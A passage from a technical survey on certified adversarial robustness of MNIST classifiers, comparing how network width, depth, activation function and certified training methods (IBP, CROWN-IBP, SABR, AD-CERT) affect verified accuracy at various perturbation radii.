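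The networks in these proofs are also very unlike MNIST classifiers. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the network in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* has hundreds of layers, and parts of it have a slope of about 10¹⁴⁸², far too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic. An MNIST network with five hidden layers of four neurons has only 20 ReLUs, so splitting them all gives at most about a million cases. Zhou and colleagues note that each fully split case is a convex problem, which is easy to solve, so a narrow MNIST network of ordinary depth is easy to verify exactly.

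## Among ordinarily trained networks, what do width and depth do to the curve?

Incomplete verifiers such as Fast-Lin and CROWN usually certify smaller radii for deeper ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Complete verification does not show a similar decline in the networks' actual robustness. Among the twelve networks of Bosman and colleagues, those with three or more hidden layers have larger critical radii on average than those with two, but adding layers beyond three makes little difference. Width has a smaller and less consistent effect. The evidence is limited because most designs have only one network, and training differed between networks.

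Many of the results below are average certified radii, not certified accuracies. If the curve shows the share of correctly classified images certified at each radius, the average equals the area under the curve but doesn't determine the curve's shape.

### Depth under Fast-Lin and CROWN

Weng and colleagues trained MNIST networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which they call 2-, 3- and 4-layer networks because they count the output layer. Zhang and colleagues later ran CROWN on the same networks, with the same 100 test images and the same randomly chosen rival digit for each. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii.

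| Hidden layers | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CLEVER estimate | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 |
| 2 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 |
| 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 |

From one hidden layer to three, the Fast-Lin radius falls by 73% and the CROWN radius by 70%. Most of the loss comes with the third layer, which cuts both radii by more than 60%, while the second cuts them by 28% and 23%, respectively. The attack distance, the size of the smallest harmful change the attack found, is 1% larger with three hidden layers than with one. It is therefore about 4 times the Fast-Lin radius with one hidden layer and 16 times with three.

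CLEVER estimates the safe radius, without proving it, by sampling the slope of the margin near each image and estimating the steepest slope. The estimated radius rises by 12% from one hidden layer to three, so this isn't evidence that the deeper networks are more fragile either.

The pattern is similar for the runner-up, the digit with the second-highest score. From one hidden layer to three, the CROWN radius against the runner-up falls from 0.0247 to 0.0086, while the attack distance again rises by 1%. The runner-up case is closer to certified accuracy, which requires a proof against all nine other digits. For the network with two hidden layers, the average Fast-Lin radius against all nine is only 1% below the radius against the runner-up.

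These averages limit the certified-accuracy curve, because the share of images with a radius of at least ε cannot exceed the average radius divided by ε. At ε = 0.05, CROWN can certify at most 49% of the correctly classified images for the network with one hidden layer and at most 17% for the network with three.

The choice of norm changes the size of the effect but not its direction. For a randomly chosen target class, the two extra layers reduce the CROWN radius by 67% in ℓ2 and by 55% in ℓ1 (the sum of absolute pixel changes). The attack distance changes by less than 1% in both norms.

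Some of the loss in certified radius depends on which linear bounds the verifier uses. CROWN's certified radius is 9% larger than Fast-Lin's with one hidden layer, 16% larger with two and 21% larger with three. Better bounds therefore help deeper networks more, but they recover only a little of the lost radius.

### Is the deeper network also less robust?

An attack may miss more of the closest adversarial examples in deeper networks, so the attack distance can stay steady even if robustness falls. Weng and colleagues' networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer show this problem. When the rival class was chosen at random, the exact distance to the closest adversarial example fell by 12% from one hidden layer to two, but the attack distance rose slightly.

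With the runner-up as the rival, however, the exact distance rose from 0.0415 to 0.0423 while the Fast-Lin radius fell by 17%, so that fall is entirely due to the verifier. Whether depth raises or lowers the exact distance depends on the choice of rival, so two tiny networks can't establish a trend.

Exact distances are not available for the three large networks, but Bosman and colleagues studied another network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, relu_4_1024. Its mean critical radius on test images was 0.068, nearly eight times the earlier network's CROWN radius against the runner-up class (0.0086) and much closer to that network's attack distance (0.086). The two networks differ in training and in clean accuracy (94.1% and 98.6%), so their critical radii may differ too. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the gap between the earlier network's CROWN radius and its attack distance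 is robustness that CROWN fails to prove.

### The depth penalty varies with the activation function

Zhang and colleagues also tested networks that replace ReLU with tanh or sigmoid, two smooth S-shaped functions. For each function they trained three MNIST networks of width 1,024, increasing the depth by one layer each time, and tuned the training to reach about the same accuracy as the ReLU networks.

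| Activation | Shallowest | One layer more | Two layers more | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.0164 | 0.0091 | 0.0060 | 63% |
| sigmoid | 0.0225 | 0.0162 | 0.0150 | 33% |

These are average CROWN radii against the runner-up class. Extra layers don't reduce the certified radius at any fixed rate. It shrinks about as much in the tanh networks as in the ReLU networks, where it falls by 65%, but only half as much in the sigmoid networks, where the last extra layer reduces it by just 7%. One possible reason is that a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, while the slopes of tanh and ReLU reach 1. Errors from early layers may therefore shrink on the way to the output, unless training makes the weights large enough to compensate.

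### Width under the same verifiers

Weng and colleagues' tiny and large networks also allow a comparison of widths 20 and 1,024 at equal depth. The radii are again averages against the runner-up class.

| Hidden layers | Width | Fast-Lin | CLEVER estimate | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0191 | 0.0235 | 0.0438 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.0226 | 0.0447 | 0.0856 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0223 | 0.0479 |
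| 2 | 1,024 | 0.0183 | 0.0509 | 0.1037 |

Making the layers 51 times as wide roughly doubles the attack distance and the CLEVER estimate, but raises the Fast-Lin radius by only 16% to 18%. The wide networks are probably more robust, but Fast-Lin certifies little of the difference. The Fast-Lin radius hardly changes with width when the rival class is a random digit, and when the rival is the least likely digit, it falls by 14% with one hidden layer and 20% with two.

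Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that extra width can reduce a deep network's certified radius more than an extra layer does. Under CROWN, a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons had an average certified radius of 0.0011 against a random rival class, while one with six hidden layers of 1,024 reached 0.0017, about 50% more. The second network's attack distance was only 17% larger, so halving the width may have made the bounds tighter, although the comparison again uses only one network of each design.

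### Five hidden layers against eight

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images were certified for each of four networks from the ERAN toolkit, two with five hidden layers and two with eight. The radius is 0.026 for width 100 and 0.015 for width 200, so the table shows the effect of depth but not of width.

| Method | 5 layers of 100 | 8 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 200 | 8 layers of 200 |
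|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 182 | 292 | 259 |
| Linear program | 201 | 223 | 344 | 307 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 269 | 477 | 392 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 384 | 601 | 528 |
| Not broken by attack | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 |

DeepPoly chooses its lines by the same rule as CROWN. FastC2V and OptC2V add the paper's tighter constraints on each neuron, FastC2V by substitution and OptC2V with a linear program.

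Adding three layers lowers the certified accuracy from OptC2V by 4.5 points at width 100 and 7.3 points at width 200. At width 100, DeepPoly and the linear program certify about 2 points more on the deeper network, so whether depth raises or lowers certified accuracy can depend on the verifier.

Part of OptC2V's loss at width 100 may come from the networks themselves. Bosman and colleagues tested networks with the same labels and found that the mean critical radius on test images fell from 0.063 with five hidden layers to 0.057 with eight. At width 200 it was 0.067 for both depths, so OptC2V's loss there more likely comes from the verifier.

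Depth also makes the linear program much slower. Its average time per image rose from 50 to 386 seconds at width 100 and from 218 to 2,825 seconds at width 200. With a five-minute limit per image, the deeper networks would lose far more certified accuracy than the table shows.

### The twelve networks under complete verification

A complete verifier removes most of these complications. The table ranks the twelve networks of Bosman and colleagues by mean critical radius on training images. Its layer counts include only hidden layers, so relu_9_200 has eight.

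| Network | Hidden layers | Width | Mean radius, training | Mean radius, test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 3 | 1,024 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 94.1% |
| relu_9_200 | 8 | 200 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 95.6% |
| net_256x4 | 4 | 256 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 99.0% |
| net_256x6 | 6 | 256 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 97.8% |
| relu_6_200 | 5 | 200 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 96.9% |
| relu_6_100 | 5 | 100 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 96.8% |
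| relu_9_100 | 8 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 95.6% |
| relu_3_50 | 2 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 96.2% |
| relu_3_100 | 2 | 100 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 96.8% |
| net | 2 | 512 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 99.6% |
| net_256x2 | 2 | 256 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 99.5% |
| nn | – | – | 0.030 | 0.027 | 75.7% |

The network relu_4_1024 also has the highest median, and nn the lowest. Excluding nn, which is a poor classifier, the four networks with two hidden layers have the lowest means on training images. On test images, relu_3_100, one of these four, ties with relu_9_100, and the other three still have lower means than all the deeper networks.

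The same step appears among networks of equal width. At width 256, going from two hidden layers to four nearly doubles the mean radius on both image sets. At width 100, going from two to five raises it by 14% on training images and 11% on test images. Further layers do not consistently increase the mean radius. From five to eight layers, it falls slightly at width 100 and rises or stays the same at width 200. From four to six layers, it falls slightly at width 256.

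Most comparisons between similar networks favour greater width, but only slightly. Within the relu series, going from width 100 to 200 raises the mean radius by 3% to 6% with five hidden layers and by 13% to 18% with eight. Going from 50 to 100 with two hidden layers lowers it by 2% on training images and raises it by 10% on test images. Between net_256x2 and net, the wider network has the larger radius. Among all four networks with two hidden layers, the two narrow ones (50 and 100) have larger radii than the two wide ones (256 and 512), but only the narrow ones belong to the relu series, so the difference may not be due to width.

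The order of the top four is uncertain. On 400 further training images, relu_9_200 had a mean of 0.067, net_256x6 had 0.069 and net_256x4 stayed at 0.072. net_256x2 remained well below net_256x4, with a mean of 0.039. Retraining each design from different starting weights could also change the results, and testing on more images can't show by how much.

### What the extra layers do to the curve

The table roughly estimates how far the curve moves at width 256, using the means and standard deviations from the 400-image samples. Its percentages are shares of correctly classified images. They could be several points off because the table assumes a log-normal distribution, which only approximately fits these networks.

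| ε | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 39% | 88% | 85% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.08 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 16% | 14% |

Going from two to four hidden layers moves the curve well to the right, and going to six moves it slightly back. The largest difference in the table is at a radius of 0.04, where most images are no longer certified for the shallow network.

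The ranking can differ at very small radii. On the first 100 training images, the smallest critical radius was 0.013 for net and 0.011 for net_256x2, higher than for any other network, while net_256x4 and net_256x6 each had an image at 0.001. But each minimum depends on a single image, and on test images net_256x4 had a higher minimum (0.011) than net_256x2 (0.007).

Complete verification also took longer on the networks with larger critical radii. Across both image sets, the search used 86 processor hours for net_256x2, 1,022 for net_256x4 and 948 for net_256x6. The extra neurons can't be the only reason, since the largest of the three wasn't the slowest. Another likely reason is that the search has to resolve queries at larger radii, where more neurons are unstable. A wider network can take longer to verify even when robustness hardly changes, as with relu_3_50 and relu_3_100, which have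 similar mean radii but took 418 and 782 hours.

### Does the trend survive differences in training?

The twelve networks came from earlier research, and their accuracies suggest that they were trained differently. The network relu_4_1024 has 3,072 hidden neurons but labels only 94.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 96.4% for relu_3_50, which has 100. A network as large as relu_4_1024 can normally fit almost all of MNIST. Its training may have stopped early or restricted the weights heavily, and either could affect its critical radii. Its first place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that width helps.

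Training could also explain why the two wide networks with two hidden layers do so badly. They label at least 99.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 96.4% and 97.1% for the two narrow ones. If fitting the training images more closely reduces critical radii in shallow networks, their poor results have little to do with width.

The evidence for depth is stronger. net_256x2 and net_256x4 have similar training accuracies, 99.5% and 99.1%, but very different critical radii. relu_3_100 and relu_6_100 are also close in accuracy, at 97.1% and 96.9%, and the deeper network again has the larger mean critical radius. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar training, but it rules out a large accuracy gap as the explanation for the different radii. The step from five to eight hidden layers is harder to interpret because training accuracy falls to 95.7% at both widths.

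Training every network for the same number of passes through the data wouldn't isolate the effect of width either. Wide networks often fit the data in fewer passes, so after ten passes a wide network may be at a later stage of training than a narrow one. Stopping each network at the same accuracy removes that difference, but the networks then train for different numbers of steps. The choice of stopping rule could therefore determine whether width appears to have an effect.

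Weng and colleagues trained their networks with the same procedure, which makes the networks easier to compare. For each design, they tried five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. The networks with two and three hidden layers reached test accuracies of 98.5% and 98.6%. However, the selected weight decay could differ between depths, and weaker decay may allow larger weights and looser bounds. Some of the 63% fall in the Fast-Lin radius between these two networks could therefore come from a difference in weight decay.

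### Convolution makes a larger difference

Layer type seems to matter more than the number or width of fully connected layers. Bosman and colleagues tested two ordinarily trained convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer and many neurons share the same weights. The mean proven radii on test images were 0.138 and 0.127, about twice the best mean among the fully connected networks. The true means may be higher, because the verifier often ran out of time or memory.

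Certified accuracy shows the same advantage. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, OptC2V certified 43.6% of test images at ε = 0.12 for an ordinarily trained network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. It certified 42.9% at only ε = 0.026 for the fully connected network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

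## How far can training push the drop to larger radii?

Certified training can keep certified accuracy on MNIST above 85% up to a radius of 0.4, whereas most ordinarily trained networks have little accuracy left at 0.2. No training method can push the drop past 0.5, because at that radius the images themselves make certification impossible for almost nine in ten test digits.

### The limit set by the images

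At a radius of 0.5, every perturbation ball contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. A classifier gives this image a single label, so it can be both correct and robust only on images of that class. The largest class in the test set is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%. A classifier that always predicts "1" reaches this limit.

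At smaller radii, the limit depends on how close images of different digits are. If two such images differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them lies in the balls of radius ε around both, and a classifier can be robust on only one of the two. *Cascading Robustness Verification* cites Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the closest MNIST training images of different classes are about 0.737 apart. Below a radius of about 0.368, the balls around training images of different classes therefore don't overlap, and a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training image would be perfectly robust on the training set.

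Test images have no such guarantee, since a new digit may lie closer to a training image of the wrong class. The limit may fall slowly above 0.368, because at first only the closest pairs of images conflict.

The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is about 81% of this limit. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs, the closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so the limit is half that, 0.106. The larger of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255, is 30% of that limit.

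### Why nearly black-and-white pixels help

Most pixels in an MNIST image are close to black or white. Two images of different digits nearly always have at least one pixel that is almost white in one and almost black in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is nearly 1.

This also gives a network a simple way to remove perturbations. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can range from 0 to 0.3 and a white one from 0.7 to 1. Two ReLUs in sequence can turn each range back into a single value:

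g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2.5 × ReLU(x − 0.3)).

For a black pixel, the inner ReLU is always 0, so g is 0. For a white pixel, the inner ReLU is at least 0.4, so the outer ReLU is 0 and g is 1. Even IBP, the crudest verifier, computes both values exactly and can therefore prove that the perturbation does not affect these pixels.

Perturbations can still change the output of g at grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of strokes. A pixel of 0.5 can range from 0.2 to 0.8, so g can take any value from 0 to 1. For a general radius ε below 0.5, ε replaces 0.3 in the function and 1/(1 − 2ε) replaces 2.5. That factor is 5 at a radius of 0.4 and 50 at 0.49, where g could turn an almost black pixel of 0.02 white after a perturbation. Large radii are therefore feasible on MNIST, but they become much harder close to 0.5.

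Trained networks may not compute exactly this function. Ordinary training does little to push a network toward anything like it, because clean images contain no perturbations to remove. The function would also help much less on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have far fewer pure black and white pixels than MNIST images.

### The IBP loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in each image's ball, but computing that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at a point found by an attack, which may be lower than the worst loss, while certified training in its original form minimises a computed upper bound on the worst loss.

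Gowal and colleagues combine the ordinary loss with an IBP bound:

L = κ × ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) × ℓ(ẑ, y).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, y is the true label, and z is the list of scores on the clean image. The list ẑ contains the worst scores that IBP allows, with the correct digit's score at its lowest and every other digit's score at its highest. The weight κ sets the balance between the two terms.

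In the small network from the worked example, with two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). The clean margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. At ε = 0.4, IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. The true lowest margin is 0.2, so the true worst loss is only 0.60. With κ = 1/2, the combined loss is the average of the clean and IBP losses, 0.68. Training on the IBP bound therefore penalises the network both for being easy to fool and for being hard to verify with IBP.

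Gowal and colleagues start training with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the training radius, while κ falls from 1 to 1/2. At ε = 0 the two loss terms are identical, so the process begins as ordinary training. Their ablation experiments showed that the gradual increase is necessary. A likely reason is that random weights make the IBP boxes of a deep network far too wide, so at the full radius the bound would at first be a poor guide to the network's real behaviour.

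The original schedule raised ε over hundreds of passes through the data. Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with starting weights that keep the boxes from growing at every layer. For a small MNIST network, each pass of IBP training took only 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method by Wong and colleagues that trains on a linear-programming bound.

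### Why looser bounds often train better

In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, IBP training gave higher certified accuracy than Wong and colleagues' linear relaxation method, even though IBP's bounds are much looser on most networks. The advantage grew with the radius. At ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 97.77% with IBP and 96.99% with Wong and colleagues' method. At ε = 0.3, it was 91.95% with IBP and 73.08% with the other method. Gowal and colleagues checked both kinds of network with an exact solver, with a linear program as a fallback, so the choice of verifier did not favour IBP.

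*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes the advantage to IBP's smoother and more continuous bounds. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line shows how a tighter bound can jump. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum ranges from −0.2 to 0.199. The negative side is slightly longer, so CROWN uses slope 0, and the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. If a small change in the weights raises the upper end to 0.2, CROWN switches to slope 1 and its lower bound drops to −0.2, while IBP's stays at 0. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't indicate that such a jump is near.

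Networks also adapt to the bound used in training. Gowal and colleagues compared the accuracy that IBP alone could certify with the result from the exact solver:

| ε | IBP alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |

On these networks, the looseness of IBP lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, because training has found weights for which the interval bounds are fairly tight.

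Loose bounds don't always have the advantage. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared four certified training methods and found that the tightest relaxation worked best for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found a similar pattern with CROWN-IBP, a method that can shift from linear relaxation to IBP during training. On CIFAR-10, a near-complete shift to IBP was essential at 8/255, while keeping more of the linear relaxation was better at 2/255. Loose bounds therefore seem to have an advantage mainly at large ℓ∞ radii, including the usual MNIST radius of 0.3.

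### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure IBP training tends to lower clean accuracy, while adversarial training produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. Most recent methods therefore train on a loss between the IBP and adversarial losses. This loss is not a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the trained network.

SABR runs IBP on a small box inside the perturbation ball instead of on the whole ball. An attack finds a harmful point, and SABR centres the box there, then moves it just far enough towards the original image to fit inside the ball. With a training radius of 0.3 and a box radius of 0.15, the centre of the box is at most 0.15 from the image in any pixel. A full-sized box gives ordinary IBP training, while a box of size zero gives adversarial training.

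MTL-IBP computes the two losses separately and adds them:

loss = w × IBP loss + (1 − w) × attack loss.

TAPS instead splits the network in two. It uses IBP for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the attack's underestimate of the worst-case loss partly offsets IBP's overestimate.

Distillation adds a second network, the teacher, which has the same design as the network being trained, the student, and has already gone through adversarial training. In De Palma's method, the student learns to keep its values in the layer before the output close to the teacher's values on the clean image, even when the student's input is perturbed. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst distance between the two sets of values. IBP gives an upper bound by taking whichever end of each student neuron's interval is further from the teacher's value. The loss mixes the two bounds.

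*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which uses only the teacher's output probabilities. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the student's probabilities on the attacked image. This gives each margin a finite target. If the teacher assigns 98% to "3" and 1% to "8", the best margin between them is ln 98, or about 4.6. With a fixed label, cross-entropy can always fall further as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up.

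The weight on the IBP loss strongly affects the results of these methods. In the AD-CERT experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering this weight step by step raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

### The best certified accuracies

The table compares the 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues with the highest certified accuracies in the two 2026 comparisons by Kaulen and colleagues and the AD-CERT developers. Clean accuracy is in brackets. The networks are convolutional, and the radius is the test radius.

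| ε | IBP training, 2018 | Best in 2026 | Method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.77% (98.94%) | 98.53% (99.25%) | AD-CERT |
| 0.2 | 95.52% (98.34%) | – | – |
| 0.3 | 91.95% (98.34%) | 94.00% (98.52%) | IBP, retuned |
| 0.4 | 85.12% (98.34%) | – | – |

The 2018 results were a large advance at 0.3, where the best earlier certified accuracy was 80.68%. Progress since then has been slower. The share of images without a certificate has fallen by about a third at 0.1, from 2.23% to 1.47%, and by a quarter at 0.3, from 8.05% to 6.00%. The 2026 comparisons test MNIST only at 0.1 and 0.3, so they don't show how much newer methods would gain at 0.2 or 0.4.

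At radius 0.3, the best result comes from the plain IBP method of 2018 with better settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over settings such as the learning rate, schedule length, κ and training radius. Their best IBP network certified 94.00% of the test images, compared with 93.98% for AD-CERT, a difference of two images in 10,000. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant, because retraining from a different random start can change a result by about that much. By this standard, none of the six methods in the AD-CERT comparison clearly beats the others at 0.1, where they range from 98.14% to 98.53%. At 0.3 they range from 93.40% to 93.98%, and only the top two beat the lowest by more than 0.5 points.

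Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has probably reached a performance barrier at radius 0.3. Balls of that radius around training images of different classes are still disjoint, so the data don't obviously impose this barrier. It may come from the method, or from the difficulty of generalizing robustness from training images to new ones.

All these figures may be slightly too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using held-out CIFAR-10 training images, the results were almost always worse. They did not repeat this check on MNIST.

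Verifier imprecision accounts for very little of the remaining loss in certified accuracy. The AD-CERT network for 0.1 has an attack accuracy of 98.55%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most two more images in 10,000. At 0.3, AD-CERT's attack accuracy is 94.64%, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.66 points.

The best achievable accuracy must fall by at least 73 points between radii 0.4 and 0.5, since a network has reached 85.12% at 0.4 and none can exceed 11.35% at 0.5.

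### How the training radius moves the curve

The 2018 results at radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 almost certainly come from one network, because they share a training radius of 0.4 and the same clean accuracy. The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one from the same study. The row for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

| Test radius | Ordinary, attack | IBP at 0.4, certified | IBP at 0.4, attack | Adversarial at 0.4, attack |
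|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 98.34% | 99.30% |
| 0.1 | 72.28% | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 95.52% | 96.10% | 97.61% |
| 0.3 | 0.37% | 91.95% | 93.88% | 96.27% |
| 0.4 | 0.36% | 85.12% | 89.66% | 94.48% |

The IBP-trained network starts one point below the ordinary one but loses certified accuracy far more slowly as the radius grows. It loses 2.8 points up to a radius of 0.2, 3.6 between 0.2 and 0.3, and 6.8 between 0.3 and 0.4. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so the IBP-trained network must have at least 95.52% at 0.1, where the ordinary network has at most 72.28%. The two curves therefore cross before 0.1.

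The steep drop comes at a smaller radius when the training radius is smaller. Maleki and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network, trained at 0.1, had a certified accuracy of 94.33% at that radius, but its attack accuracy at 0.15 was only 32%. The network trained at 0.4 is still above 95% at 0.15. The networks differ in design and training quality, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

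A training radius somewhat above the test radius often gives the best result. Gowal and colleagues trained three network designs, each at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and tested every network at radii from 0 to 0.45. Their headline result at 0.1 comes from a network trained at 0.2, and those at 0.2 and 0.3 come from the network trained at 0.4. They explain that robustness generalises better when the training radius is larger. A network that is robust on its training images up to 0.1 but barely beyond will probably fail at that radius on some new images, and a larger training radius leaves a margin.

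Too large a margin lowers accuracy at small radii. The network trained at 0.4 cannot match AD-CERT's 98.53% at a test radius of 0.1, because it classifies only 98.34% of clean images correctly. The best training radius therefore depends on the test radius, and one network is unlikely to be best at every radius.

A more recent set of results at several radii is too inconsistent to show the shape of a curve. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, tested small recursive networks on 512 random MNIST images per radius. They list these certified accuracies:

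| Training | ε = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBP, radius 1/255 | 18% | 47% | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 30% | 43% | 63% | 65% | 60% |

If the second row came from one network, its certified accuracy at 0.01 would be at least about 78%, not 18%, because certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. With random samples of 512 images, each figure would typically vary by only about two points. The row may combine results from different networks, or some of the radii or results may be wrong. Until Deshmukh and colleagues explain the rise, the comparison between training methods is unreliable too.

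### The cost in clean accuracy

On MNIST, certified training now lowers clean accuracy only slightly. The AD-CERT networks have a clean accuracy of 99.25% for a radius of 0.1 and 98.85% for 0.3, which is 0.22 and 0.58 points below their adversarially trained teachers (99.47% and 99.43%).

Earlier methods lost far more clean accuracy at large radii. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with Wong and colleagues' linear-programming bound had a clean accuracy of 98.92% for a radius of 0.1, 96.78% for 0.2 and 86.48% for 0.3. The IBP-trained network still had 98.34% with a training radius of 0.4. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from the training method, since much higher clean accuracy is possible on MNIST at these radii.

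Some trade-off remains. Kaulen and colleagues looked for networks that no other setting of the same method could beat on both clean and certified accuracy. Three of their results at 0.3 are:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 98.77% | 93.43% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66% | 93.73% |
| IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% |

From the first row to the last, certified accuracy rises by 0.57 points and clean accuracy falls by 0.25. Both differences are close to the variation between training runs, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

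The loss of clean accuracy is much larger on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's at a radius of 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255. The loss on MNIST is probably small largely because the pixels are nearly black and white, which lets a network ignore large perturbations without losing much information about the digit.

### Can certified training make a network less robust?

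A network with higher certified accuracy can still have lower robust accuracy, because certified training may give up some robustness to make proofs easier. De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested this by attacking networks from certified and adversarial training with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. In most of their comparisons, the best certified training method had lower accuracy than adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack. The gap under attack reached 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

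On MNIST, the best certified method was 6 points less accurate under attack than adversarial training for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.75. It was slightly more accurate for ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, the only exception to the general pattern of certified methods doing worse.

Their experiments on artificial data suggest a reason. They placed two classes on concentric spheres and trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. As they moved the spheres closer together, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 35 points in accuracy under attack. A larger radius also widened the gap. A relaxation treats the network as if it had to withstand more than the actual perturbations, which does the most harm when the classes are close together relative to the radius. MNIST classes are far apart relative to a radius of 0.1.

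The evidence at larger radii on MNIST conflicts. In the table from Gowal and colleagues, the adversarially trained network has higher accuracy under PGD attack than the IBP-trained one at every radius, and its lead grows from 1.5 points at 0.2 to 4.8 at 0.4. However, PGD can miss adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues show an image on which 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points failed to find one that exhaustive search found. If PGD misses more adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks than on IBP-trained ones, the true gap is smaller.

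The AD-CERT results suggest the opposite. At radius 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, higher than the teacher's 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. The student is therefore at least as robust as its adversarially trained teacher on this test set, though the margin may be as small as 15 images in 10,000. Adversarial training may be able to produce a more robust network than this teacher, since the one Gowal and colleagues trained at radius 0.4 kept 96.27% accuracy under PGD at a test radius of 0.3.

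## What do width and depth change in networks trained to be certified?

Larger networks usually have higher certified accuracy after certified training, but the gains shrink quickly as networks grow. On MNIST, enlarging small convolutional networks adds one to seven percentage points, while making a standard seven-layer network four times as wide adds less than half a point. Adding layers helps up to about seven. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from colour photographs, where more layers lower certified accuracy. With some training methods, larger networks can also have lower certified accuracy at a large radius.

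Unlike ordinary training, certified training pushes the weights towards values that keep the bounds tight. A larger network has more combinations of weights that do this, but its bounds also tend to be looser at the start of training.

### Width and depth at ε = 0.1

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) varied width and depth separately on MNIST. The convolutional networks were trained on a linear-relaxation bound at ε = 0.1, and the same kind of bound was used to certify the test images. The width of a convolutional layer is its number of filters, which are small sets of weights that the layer applies across the image. The network Wide(k) has two convolutional layers with 4k and 8k filters, then a fully connected layer of 128k neurons. Deep(k) has k convolutional layers with 8 filters each, followed by k layers with 16.

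| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide(1) | 97.73% | 93.49% |
| Wide(2) | 98.45% | 94.54% |
| Wide(4) | 98.67% | 95.06% |
| Wide(8) | 98.68% | 95.21% |
| Wide(16) | 98.64% | 94.73% |
| Deep(1) | 98.22% | 94.72% |
| Deep(2) | 98.72% | 95.63% |
| Deep(3) | 98.85% | 95.80% |

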